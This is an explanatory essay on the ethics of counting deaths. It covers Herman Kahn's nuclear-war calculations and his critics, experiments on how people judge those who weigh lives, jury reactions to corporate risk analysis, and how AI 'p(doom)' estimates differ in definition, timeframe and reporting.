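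It isn't clear that the words changed Cohn. The political scientist Paul Musgrave thinks that people change because they want to belong to a powerful group: "You transform, and then your language follows." He also points out, in *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, that Cohn reports one person's experience of one small part of the nuclear world. Her own description gives his explanation some support. The workshop provided luxurious rooms and a large honorarium, and its lecturers kept mentioning what they had told President Kennedy. Cohn encountered the vocabulary, the company and the privileges together, so her account can't show which of them changed her.

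Colleen Larkin read Cohn's article as an undergraduate and later became a scholar of nuclear strategy. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025), she admits she has felt frustrated with outsiders who recoil from the field's jargon, although she thinks recoiling is probably the most normal response. She believes anyone who works on the subject needs some detachment. One of her questions for future research is whether sanitized language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

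There is testimony that the language affects what its speakers feel, but little evidence that it affects what governments do. Cohn herself suspected that the analysts' reasoning mostly served as "an ideological curtain" for decisions officials made for other reasons. If she was right, plainer words would change few of those decisions.

Cohn also came to think that vivid words would not fix the problem, because the reasoning itself left people out. She quotes a 1985 article about an imagined world in which each missile carries one warhead. Destroying an enemy missile in its underground silo takes about two warheads, so an attacker uses two missiles for each one it destroys. If both sides start with 1,000 missiles and one side fires all of them, it destroys 500 and has none left, while its victim still has 500. The article concluded that "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed."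 This makes sense only if one counts missiles and ignores people, since a thousand nuclear weapons have just exploded on the victim's country and the attacker's country is untouched.

Cohn's complaint is almost the reverse of Newman's. Newman attacked Kahn, who put the number of dead in the first column of his table, while Cohn attacked calculations that left the dead out. When she rewrote a strategist's sentence about limited "collateral damage" in plainer words, she included a number, writing of the "immediate mass murder of 10 million women, men, and children". If Cohn is right, counting the dead is better than leaving them out, provided the person counting says what the number refers to.

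### Does the surgeon comparison hold?

Kahn uses the surgeon analogy in his answers about both motives and language. But people accept a surgeon's detachment because the patient has agreed to the operation and the surgeon is operating for the patient's good. Whether the same is true of the people in a war plan depends on which people one has in mind.

American civilians come closest. They stand to benefit from a study of shelters, which is meant to save them, but it's less clear that they consent. Kahn wanted the public to take part in such decisions, and one could say that voters consent to a defense policy when they elect the government that runs it. But they can't consent to risks that the government hides from them, and it kept its own casualty estimates secret for decades. The benefit is also less certain if the government builds shelters partly to make a threat of nuclear war over Europe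 believable, as Kahn hoped it would.

Soviet civilians had not agreed to an American attack and would not have gained from one. A closer medical comparison would be a surgeon who takes organs from an unwilling person to save somebody else. The surgeon's calm and skill would not excuse the operation. A defender of nuclear deterrence can reply that the threat of attack also protected Soviet citizens, by preventing war. That may well be true, but they benefited from the threat only as long as it was never carried out.

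The comparison is weakest for people in countries that weren't fighting. The Economist's *What would nuclear war look like in the 21st century?* describes the American war plan of 1960, under which fallout might have killed perhaps 300 million people in China even if China had stayed out of the war. Kahn seems to have seen this problem, since he wrote of the risks Americans were "thrusting on others", but he didn't revise the comparison.

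An earlier version of the analogy, which Kahn first used in October 1961, holds up better. In a letter to the magazine *Worldview* titled *On Thermonuclear War*, like his book, Kahn (1961) asked whether readers of a treatise on cancer surgery would become indifferent to pain and death if the author didn't keep repeating that the purpose was to save lives. Writing a treatise doesn't involve cutting anyone open, so the question of consent doesn't arise. Estimating the deaths in a war is also a kind of study, and a person may do it without the permission of everyone in the estimate.

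But the treatise is supposed to save lives. Kahn's work on shelters and arms control fairly plainly had that purpose. It is harder to say the same of his case for a believable American first strike, although he thought it would prevent wars. Cohn found strategists using surgical language for the bombing itself, such as "surgically clean strikes" on weapons and command centers. American government estimates of the dead from such strikes ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

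### Can morality come afterwards?

William Lee Miller, who reviewed Kahn's book in Worldview in April 1961, rejected attacks on Kahn's character. He thought it absurd to blame writers for the world they discuss. But he considered the book amoral. He wrote that calculation could "yield important knowledge" but was "fatally defective" at the highest moral and philosophical level. He believed that people should contemplate modern war with awe and with a moral revulsion they should not try to overcome.

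Kahn told Worldview that he was very sympathetic to this objection and agreed that a technical approach was not enough. But he argued that moral judgements need facts, or they will rest on ignorance and error. He said he had written for specialists, who would have found the book less persuasive if he had kept stressing how terrible the subject was. In his view, some people sometimes had to suspend their awe long enough to find out exactly what everyone was talking about.

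Kahn supported this with Miller's own remark that even clergymen grow insensitive to holiness by constantly handling holy things, which he took to mean that nobody can work in a state of awe. The insensitivity Miller described is also a harm of the work, and Cohn described it from experience a quarter of a century later.

Kahn ended by saying that humane and mathematical language were both necessary but neither was sufficient. By then the two men disagreed about little except whether specialists can do the technical part separately and leave the moral part to others.

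Philip Green, a political scientist who later wrote *Deadly Logic*, doubted that anyone could put a number on the value of something like national survival. In his essay for the magazine *Dissent*, he called values "the primal question of deterrence theory". Much of that theory borrowed from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. To use game theory, an analyst must first put a number on how good or bad each outcome is. Green thought other writers had already made the difficulty of doing this clear, among them Anatol Rapoport, author of *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960).

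Suppose a president must choose between surrendering and fighting a war that would kill 40 million people. The calculation favors war if an analyst decides that surrender is as bad as 50 million deaths, but it favors surrender if the analyst decides that it is as bad as 30 million. The arithmetic is correct both times, and it can't determine which value to use. The analyst has to make that moral judgement first, and a reader who sees only the result may not notice that anyone made it.

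Kahn had told Miller that he used no formal game theory in his book and that its critics were objecting to too much rationality. Green agreed that Kahn relied on the theory only informally, but thought his choice of options raised the same problem. Kahn argued for the ability to strike first, and Green wondered why he hadn't considered a desperate search for ways to disarm, which his picture of nuclear war could have supported just as well. As stated, this criticism is unfair, because Kahn did ask whether the United States should disarm unilaterally, and The Harvard Crimson counted at least 15 concrete arms control proposals in *On Thermonuclear War*. Green's general point still holds, because an analyst who leaves out an option has in effect rejected it without giving a reason.

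Kahn had a sharper answer for critics who spoke of the "icy rationality" of places like RAND: "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" This is a good reply to anyone who wants feeling to replace calculation, but it doesn't answer Miller, who wanted both. Kahn also assumed that unemotional people make fewer mistakes, even though he had told Congress that his own group had no faith in one of its main calculations about recovery.

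Other critics said that calculation was useless because the leaders who start wars may be irrational. Kahn answered that an engineer can use rational methods to design a safety system for an insane asylum, allowing for the inmates' behavior, and that nobody would give the job to an inmate. But an engineer can find out how inmates behave, while deterrence theory assumes how leaders will behave. Green pointed out that deterrence works only if most leaders of all the major nuclear powers act rationally most of the time, and towards the particular ends that the theory assigns to them, which he called a heroic assumption.

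Rand Rosenblatt made the moral objection more practical in *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*, his 1965 review of Kahn's next book, *On Escalation*. He denied that Kahn was justifying mass murder, but thought that those who called Kahn "cold-blooded" were partly right but had not taken their criticism far enough. By "rational" force Kahn meant force that stays under control and serves its purpose, whatever the purpose is, so his models left out who was fighting and why. Rosenblatt thought this might be adequate for a confrontation between superpowers over Berlin, but not for Vietnam, where the United States was escalating gradually and carefully and the enemy was not responding as the models implied. If Rosenblatt was right, leaving out people's reasons for fighting had made the analysis less accurate as well as less humane.

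### Does grading disasters make some acceptable?

In Kahn's table, a war with 20 million dead is better than one with 40 million. Some critics feared that people who got used to such comparisons would start to find the smaller war tolerable.

This doesn't follow, because an outcome can be better than every other on a list and still be unacceptable. Someone who would rather lose a finger than a hand still doesn't want to lose a finger. As Kahn had argued, refusing to compare wars would also remove the reason for trying to limit the deaths in a war.

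The more serious worry is that counting the dead could make nuclear war more likely. The New York Review of Books wrote in 1965 that people don't want anyone to take the mystery out of nuclear war, because for most of them "its unthinkability is the only guarantee of its improbability". On this view, a leader who learns that a country can survive a nuclear war becomes a little more willing to risk one.

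This can be true even if everything in the table is correct. Suppose that shelters would cut the deaths in a war from 80 million to 40 million, and that the chance of war without shelters is 1%. The expected number of deaths is then

0.01 × 80 million = 800,000.

If the shelters make leaders bolder and the chance of war rises to 2%, the expected number is

0.02 × 40 million = 800,000.

The shelters have saved nobody on average. In general, a measure that halves the deaths in a war reduces the expected deaths only if it less than doubles the chance of war. Anyone who makes this objection to a particular measure therefore needs to estimate both the deaths and the change in the chance of war, which is far harder to estimate.

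According to the same reviewer, Kahn replied that nations would take such risks anyway and might as well understand them. The reviewer thought this was not a bad answer. But it is complete only if understanding the risks has no effect on how often nations take them. Kahn also thought exaggeration was dangerous. People who assume that any nuclear war means total annihilation, he wrote, will not bother to prepare for one, and may press either for a preventive war or for giving in to the enemy.

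Kahn's work could also alarm readers. The critic Norman Podhoretz wrote that to convince a skeptic that the balance of terror offered no security, he would recommend Kahn's works sooner than those of the nuclear pacifists. Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005) quotes this and replies that the balance of terror did work in the end. Kahn's critics expected the same writing to make readers complacent, so we can't tell by reasoning alone which reaction would be more common.

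### Estimates and prices

Kahn's 1962 chapter contains a long list of questions that he and his colleagues had tried to answer. They asked what conditions would be like if an attack leveled fifty of America's largest cities, and how many million American lives a president would risk by standing firm in a crisis. They also asked whether Americans were really risking the end of all human life and, if so, whether they were willing to. The first question requires an estimate of harm, and the second requires a prediction of what someone else would accept. Only the question about willingness requires people to decide what risk they would accept themselves.

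Kahn defended the whole list with arguments that suit only the estimates and predictions. He compared his critics to ancient kings who punished messengers for bringing bad news. But messengers have no say in the events they report. A person who says that 20 million deaths would be acceptable to defend an ally is making a choice, largely about other people's lives, and others may fairly ask what gives that person the right to make it.

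Someone could therefore hold that estimating how many people would die is permissible, even necessary, but that saying in advance how many deaths would be acceptable is wrong. One critic gave Kahn an argument for something like this view. A parent who can save only one of two children from a burning building will choose on the spur of the moment. Agonizing over the choice beforehand would make no difference, the critic said, and doing so in front of the children would be particularly bad.

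Kahn granted that this might be true of the parent, but said it was not true of a nation, whose choices in a crisis depend on what it has prepared. A government that has built no shelters and has only one war plan can't invent better options in an afternoon. This is a strong argument for estimating losses, but a weaker one for publishing the losses a government would accept. A government might need to know that figure privately, but an enemy who learns it also learns how much damage to threaten.

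Any country that keeps nuclear weapons accepts some risk of mass death, whether or not its leaders say how much. Kahn made this point against people who would object to nuclear weapons only if they threatened everyone on earth. He asked whether they were willing to argue that it is all right to risk half a billion or a billion lives "but not three billion". They too had a limit on how many lives they would put at risk, though they had not stated it.

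Christianity Today's *How to Think the Unthinkable* (2005) quotes H. Stuart Hughes, a campaigner for disarmament, who thought a person could at best make such choices "in the agony of conscience", accepting that every option is partly wrong. Hughes was talking about the decision, while Kahn's strongest remarks about detachment concern the research that comes before it. A person could estimate the deaths as coolly as Kahn did and still agonize over what to do about them. Kahn's readers had more reason to complain when he discussed the decision in the same detached tone as the research.

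### Reviewers who blamed something else

Several reviewers thought the fuss over Kahn's morals had distracted people from his other faults. The New York Review of Books concluded that he "may not really be such a monster after all". It called his first book a "perfect model of political naivety", in which a physicist had mixed sharp analysis of nuclear strategy with dubious political judgements. It also said his loose vocabulary made him seem callous when he was probably only trying to be unemotional.

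New Left Review criticized Kahn's evidence. It agreed that civil defense could reduce the number of deaths, but remarked that a nuclear war on earth would also cause very few casualties if everyone moved to the moon. The difficulty was one of degree, and the reviewer thought Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions. If correct, this criticism is more damaging than Newman's, because Kahn defended his detachment mainly by saying it produced useful knowledge.

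The Harvard Crimson's review of *On Thermonuclear War* was largely favorable. The reviewer thought Kahn's precision set him apart from writers who ignored the gap between an idea and its execution. Many writers would recommend that the country "alert our strategic forces" and stop there, but Kahn specified what that could mean, such as putting more bombers on alert, starting the countdown on missiles and sending decision-makers to protected posts. The reviewer also predicted that anyone who finished the book would be furious, and that the target of their anger would depend almost entirely on what they already believed.

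More than forty years later, Kahn found a sympathetic reader in Jack Harris, vice-chairman of British Pugwash, part of an international movement of scientists who work to reduce the nuclear danger. In *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* (Times Higher Education, 2005), Harris noted that Kahn had "nonchalantly mentioned casualties in the tens of millions" and upset a public that didn't want to think about them. He observed that the public still didn't want to, although the United States and Russia had thousands of warheads left. He wrote, "Perhaps we need another Herman Kahn to shake our complacency."

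## Experiments on how people judge those who calculate with lives

James Newman judged Herman Kahn's character from a book of calculations. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people make similar inferences, usually by describing someone who weighs lives and asking volunteers what they think of that person. The volunteers often think worse of someone who weighs a life against money, or who would kill one person to save five. But in the main experiments, the person being judged always makes or recommends a choice, so the experiments don't test how people react to someone who only estimates how many people will die.

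### A liver transplant or a million dollars

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked 228 people to judge Robert, an imaginary hospital administrator. In one version, Robert could spend $1 million to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend it on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. This is a *taboo trade-off*, because it sets something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In the other version, Robert had one liver for two dying boys, which the researchers called a *tragic trade-off* because it sets one life against another.

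They also varied what Robert chose and how he chose it. Some participants read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it very difficult and took a lot of time and thought. The researchers combined participants' ratings of how bad, foolish, unfair, immoral and disgusting the decision was into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and keeping the money, participants were least outraged if he quickly saved the boy (1.51) and most outraged if he thought for a long time and kept the money (5.71). Thinking for a long time raised their outrage even if he then saved Johnny (about 3.4).

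His choice still affected outrage more than deliberation did. Keeping the money raised average outrage from 2.45 to 5.41, while deliberating raised it from 3.23 to 4.48. In the story with two boys, deliberating lowered outrage from 4.37 to 3.18, and which boy he saved made almost no difference.

Tetlock and colleagues attribute the results to commitments that rule out comparison. In their view, a parent who works out a fair price for a child has failed as a parent, even if the parent refuses to sell. "To compare is to destroy," they wrote, and on their theory the damage grows with the time spent comparing. They also found that people who had read about the taboo trade-off were more willing to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation than people who had read about the tragic one (4.88 against 4.06 out of 7). They suggest that merely reading about the taboo trade-off made people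 feel dirty and want to make up for it, but concede that participants may have just decided that hospitals needed more organs.

The experiment has a weakness as evidence about calculation, because nobody told the participants that Robert had calculated anything. They knew only that he had found it hard to choose between a child and a million dollars, which implies that the money tempted him. Participants might have thought better of an administrator who spent the same time working out how to pay for the transplant.

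Groups also differ in what they consider taboo. In an earlier experiment, the team recruited 127 politically active students and compared the 90 who clearly fitted one of four ideologies. Proposals to buy and sell such things as body organs, votes and adoption rights caused far more outrage (4.48) than ordinary purchases (2.68), but the libertarians hardly minded them. There were only 12 libertarians, so this finding is rough, but it suggests how defense analysts could come to treat a comparison as routine even though outsiders find it obscene.

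### Helping without looking at the price

Suppose two friends each agree to lend you money, one immediately and the other after working out what the loan will cost. You get the money either way, but the second friend might refuse next time if the cost is higher. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) used game theory to show that an arrangement in which people help without considering what they might lose can be stable, meaning that neither side gains by abandoning it.

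Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea with real people in two economic games. One player could pay to help someone, and another player then decided how much money to trust the first with. In the first experiment, the helper could choose whether to look up the exact cost before deciding. In the second, the researchers measured how long the helper took to decide. People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Other players trusted these helpers more, and the helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

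Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, later retested one central result from each of 26 online experiments, and 14 replicated. The result from Jordan and colleagues did not, although the new sample had 1,826 people and the original had 735. The failure doesn't refute everything Jordan and colleagues reported, because the project tested only one of their results, but it makes that result much less secure.

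Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran five larger experiments, with 1,306 pairs of players in each, and registered their predictions in advance. They again found that not checking the cost of helping was a sign of trustworthiness. They found mixed evidence that observers trusted such helpers more, which is the question relevant to Kahn's reputation. The effect did not appear for players who paid to punish a cheat.

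Two of the five experiments come closer to casualty accounting, because a player could check how the help or punishment would affect the other person before deciding. Kahn did something similar when he worked out what various wars would do to other people. Engeler and Raihani expected observers to prefer punishers who had checked, reasoning that a decent person wants to know how much harm a punishment will do. The results for punishment were inconclusive. In the helping experiment, checking affected observers' trust in people who refused to help more than their trust in people who helped. These experiments therefore give little support to the idea that checking the consequences makes a person look bad.

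### The man on the footbridge

People more reliably lose trust in someone who calculates with lives when the calculation favors killing a person. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) used a puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a large stranger is pushed off a footbridge into its path. Participants read two other people's answers. One said that pushing him was right because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". The other said that killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences.

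The first answer is *consequentialist*, which means it judges an act by its results. The best-known consequentialist theory is utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare. The second answer is *deontological*, which means it treats some acts as wrong whatever their results. Among 195 participants, the person who refused to push scored much higher for both morality and trustworthiness. The gaps were 1.1 for morality and 1.07 for trustworthiness in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

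In later studies, participants decided how much of a small sum to hand to each person. The experimenters increased the amount handed over, and participants hoped to get some of it back. The researchers also changed the dilemma. In one version, a switch opens a trapdoor under the stranger, so nobody has to push him. In another, a switch diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of five.

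| Dilemma | Participants | Share sent to the person who would not sacrifice one | Share sent to the person who would | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trapdoor, imaginary money | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Side track, imaginary money | 122 | 53% | 59% | 0.17, not statistically significant |

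Every row has the same arithmetic, five lives against one, but people who would sacrifice the one lost trust only in the first three. In the footbridge and trapdoor cases, the stranger's body stops the trolley. The worker on the side track dies as a side effect, and the plan would work just as well if he weren't there. Everett and colleagues conclude that participants distrust someone who would use a person as a mere tool. A larger study, with 740 participants and real money, supported this. The gap in money was 0.31 for the footbridge and a negligible 0.13 for the side track. When asked whom they would rather play with, 70% of those who read about the footbridge chose the person who refused to push, but 64% of those who read about the side track chose the person who would divert the trolley.

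Willingness to kill doesn't always reduce trust. In another of their dilemmas, a soldier caught in a trap begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death. Participants sent more money to someone who would kill the soldier (64%) than to someone who refused on principle (51%), although they rated the second person as more moral.

The footbridge result has held up better than the one about checking costs. The entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* in FORRT's replication database lists a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) also calls the earlier evidence consistent, but argues that the preference has exceptions.

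### Could this person be moved to sacrifice you?

Everett and colleagues explain the distrust by the way people choose partners. People can't see what a stranger values, so they infer it from the stranger's moral judgements. Someone who would push one man to save five might do the same to you if that would save more people. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman imagined himself as the calculator in a conversation with Crockett, published by Edge as *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*. He said you could not trust him because "under some circumstances, I might decide to break the rule" in dealing with you. Pizarro said in a press release carried by Newswise that people want partners who stay loyal "even when the mathematics of doing so don't necessarily work out".

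This explains why people can agree with a calculation and still prefer not to depend on someone who makes it. About three participants in ten thought that pushing the stranger was right, but they generally trusted the pusher and the person who refused to push about equally. In the study with imaginary money, they even expected the person who refused to return more.

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* extends the argument with a mathematical model in which one person decides whether to contribute to a shared project and another uses that decision to judge whether the first can be relied on. In the model, a contribution earns trust by showing that the contributor is willing to sacrifice something, and the size of the benefit to everyone else makes no difference. If people judge strategists in this way, Kahn's defense that his calculations were useful could not have reassured readers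 who distrusted him, because they wanted to know what he would be prepared to do to them.

Visible reluctance helps somewhat. In a study of 292 people, Everett and colleagues told participants that the person choosing had found the decision either very easy or very difficult. Participants thought someone who would push the stranger was more moral if that person had found the decision hard (d = 0.55), though they didn't entrust such a person with significantly more money. Robert was also judged more favorably when he agonized over which of the two boys should get the single liver. People want no hesitation when the choice is between a life and money, but they seem to want a lot of it when the choice is between two lives. Kahn seldom showed any hesitation, so his jokes may have hurt his reputation more than his table did, although nobody has run that experiment.

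Observers who judge such people harshly may also be partly right. Everett and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who endorsed sacrificing one person to save many tended to be less averse to harming others in everyday situations and to score higher on antisocial traits. These are average tendencies among people who approve of a killing, so they are poor evidence about someone who estimates deaths to plan shelters.

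The footbridge results don't show how people judge donors who give wherever their money will save most lives. Everett (2018) points out in *The costs of being consequentialist* that consequentialism involves both a readiness to harm some people for the sake of others and *impartial beneficence*, which means treating everyone's well-being as equally important. A donor who sends money abroad because it saves more lives there shows the impartiality without harming anyone. The explanation in terms of partners does suggest a milder worry, since the donor's friends and family may wonder whether they come first.

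### Juries and the Ford Pinto

Companies weigh lives against money whenever they decide how safe to make a product. The notorious American example is an internal Ford memo about the Pinto, a small car. In the usual account, which MacCoun repeats in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, Ford compared costs and benefits and decided against a safety alteration that would have cost eleven dollars a car. The news caused great controversy.

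*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) argues that juries punish companies for analyzing risks and costs at all. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers suffered severe burns in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. According to Viscusi, the award was so large partly because the company had analyzed the risk of fire and the cost of changing the design.

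Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan and killed. The family's lawyers blamed a faulty door latch and said Chrysler's senior officials had "coldbloodedly" calculated that concealing the defect would be cheaper than fixing it. A fix would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the dead child and ignore how unlikely the accident was.

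But we can't tell from the Chrysler verdict whether the jury objected to the analysis. If a million vans had needed the part, the repair would have cost $600,000, which is very little if it would have saved even one child. A juror who rejected Chrysler's view that the latch posed no significant risk could have punished the company for a bad decision, however the company reached it.

Viscusi gave invented cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost, even when the analysis was sound and followed methods that government regulators use. Viscusi's later article *Punitive Damages* again found that mock jurors punished companies for such balancing, though the size of the awards depended on how the trial presented the economics. Judges may be less likely to react this way. Viscusi's *Jurors,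 Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that a sample of state judges held fewer mistaken beliefs about risk than jury-eligible citizens and were less inclined to insist on zero risk.

All this evidence comes from one researcher, and the mock jurors may have been punishing the company for knowing about the danger and failing to act, not for doing the calculation. A written analysis proves that the company knew, and many people think it worse to leave a known defect in place than to overlook one. Either way, a company that expects such punishment has a reason to make the same decision and write nothing down.

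### Which statements resemble the tested cases?

Kahn's proposal to sell the more contaminated milk at a lower price after a nuclear war is the closest his work comes to a taboo trade-off. The experiment with Johnny suggests that many listeners would be angry at any discussion of that price, even if the government ended up paying for clean milk.

Kahn came closest to the situation the partner theory describes when he asked how many American deaths would be acceptable for the defense of Europe. An American who read the answers could reasonably wonder whether they would be among the dead. But those Americans would die as a side effect of keeping a promise, like the worker on the side track. When strategists planned to threaten Soviet cities, the civilians there were more like the man on the footbridge, because the threat depended on the prospect of their deaths.

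The table of postwar states has no close counterpart in the experiments. It compares one death toll with another, and when a choice had lives on both sides, participants preferred people who thought it over slowly. The table also contains no recommendation to kill anyone. Kahn did weigh money against lives when he argued for spending more on defenses, but he chose the lives. He resembles the Robert who thinks for a long time and then saves Johnny, and participants moderately disapproved of that Robert.

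Statements about AI divide in a similar way. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone involves no trade-off, so none of these studies shows how people judge him for giving it. A direct test would describe two people who recommend the same precaution, only one of whom puts a number on the danger. Timothy Gowers's calculation of the expected lives that mathematicians might save is closer to the impartial donor's reasoning, since he doesn't propose harming anyone.

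Someone who says that a 10% risk of extinction is worth running, by contrast, does propose a trade. By Tetlock's theory, people's reaction should depend heavily on what would be gained in return. Accepting the risk for a company's profits is a taboo trade-off, so careful thought will make the speaker look worse, whereas it should help if the gain is cures for people who would otherwise die, because that trade-off is tragic. An AI company that publishes its own estimate of the danger and keeps building looks more like Viscusi's defendants, since it has put its knowledge of the risk on record.

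## What a p(doom) figure states and how it is produced

Two people who both give a p(doom) of 10% may be estimating different events, over different periods and on different assumptions.

### From LessWrong to the newspapers

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong. This forum is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, whose members try to improve their reasoning and have long discussed the dangers of AI. For years, they and some AI researchers used the term as shorthand and as something of a dark joke.

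The term p(doom) spread in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that year, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning the public about catastrophe. In December The New York Times presented p(doom) as Silicon Valley's grim new metric. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records. After Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026, Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

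As the figures spread, people often dropped the dates and conditions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a range of 5% to 50% in a question-and-answer session on LessWrong in May 2011. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) quotes that range in the present tense, next to much newer figures.

### One percentage, several questions

Philip Tetlock, who ran the experiment about Johnny's liver transplant, is better known for his work on forecasting. He noticed that many experts make predictions too vague to be held to. Harford explains that Tetlock addressed this by giving each forecast a measurable outcome and a deadline, both of which many p(doom) figures lack.

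People disagree most about what counts as doom. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a range of 5% to 50%, depending on how doom is defined. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who later led research at the US government's AI safety institute, estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%, but lists of p(doom) figures usually show only the 50%.

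The deadline can matter just as much. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers one decade. The philosopher Toby Ord also gives AI about 10%, but over roughly a century, and he counts any existential catastrophe. If Hubinger's 10% applied afresh to every decade, the chance of extinction within a century would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

That assumption may well be wrong, since most of the danger could come in the years when AI first overtakes people. Even so, the two 10% figures reflect different levels of worry.

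Some figures are also conditional on advanced AI existing. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, gave 50% in October 2026 for the case where somebody creates superintelligence. The overall probability is that figure multiplied by the chance that somebody does. If that chance is 40%, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so a person who says 50% and a person who says 20% may agree completely.

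P(doom) figures also differ in which causes they count. Scribner describes two broad routes to catastrophe, in which people either use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Growiec and Prettner count only AI takeovers and point out that accidents and deliberate misuse would raise the total. Aaronson's range covers every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role.

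A single group's answers can show how much the question matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The table gives the median answers, so half the experts gave a higher figure and half a lower one.

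| Assumed AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A journalist could accurately report either 0.08% or 62% as these experts' estimate of the chance of an AI disaster. None of the figures is a probability of extinction, since a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

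Readers can easily confuse p(doom) with estimates of other harms. Scribner's explanation of p(doom) includes a chart in which experts give a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. In that study, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses with no deaths.

### Four people's figures

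Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a range of 10% to 25%. In September 2025 Axios quoted him as saying there was a 25% chance "that things go really, really badly". Those words could cover extinction, a dictatorship or a war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited the same Axios article for a much more specific claim, a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

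In June 2024 Hinton told METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that his independent impression was above 50% but that his figure after considering everything was 10% to 20%. He bases the higher figure on his own reasoning and lowers it because other well-informed people are less worried. Growiec and Prettner list him at about 50%, but he repeated the lower range on CNN in August 2026. In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

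Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is probably the best-known pessimist. Lists of p(doom) figures put his above 95%, usually without a date. He and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. That claim is conditional, so a person could accept it and still have a low p(doom) if they were confident that governments would stop anyone from building such a system.

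Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, prefers comparisons. Lists of p(doom) figures usually give his as "less than 0.01%", in line with his remark that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. Scribner reports that by 2026 LeCun was calling any guess a wild one but said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The second comparison allows a far higher number than the first. Someone who gave nuclear war a 4% chance of devastating the world this century could give AI doom a 1% chance and agree with the second comparison.

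Other leaders avoid numbers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, settled in October 2025 for "big enough to take seriously".

### Surveys of AI researchers

People appear in these lists because they are famous or outspoken, but a survey can put the same question to a whole field. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). About 15% of those invited took part.

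The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the full wording and reports the result from 1,321 answers. Other randomly chosen respondents got a version with a deadline or one about losing control.

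| What would cause extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet it got the higher median. Different people answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The wording about losing control may have made a disaster easier to imagine. People also like round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a fairly small shift in opinion can double a median.

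The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and the tenth says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Both figures are correct, but a newspaper can make the same group look nearly three times as worried by reporting the mean instead of the median.

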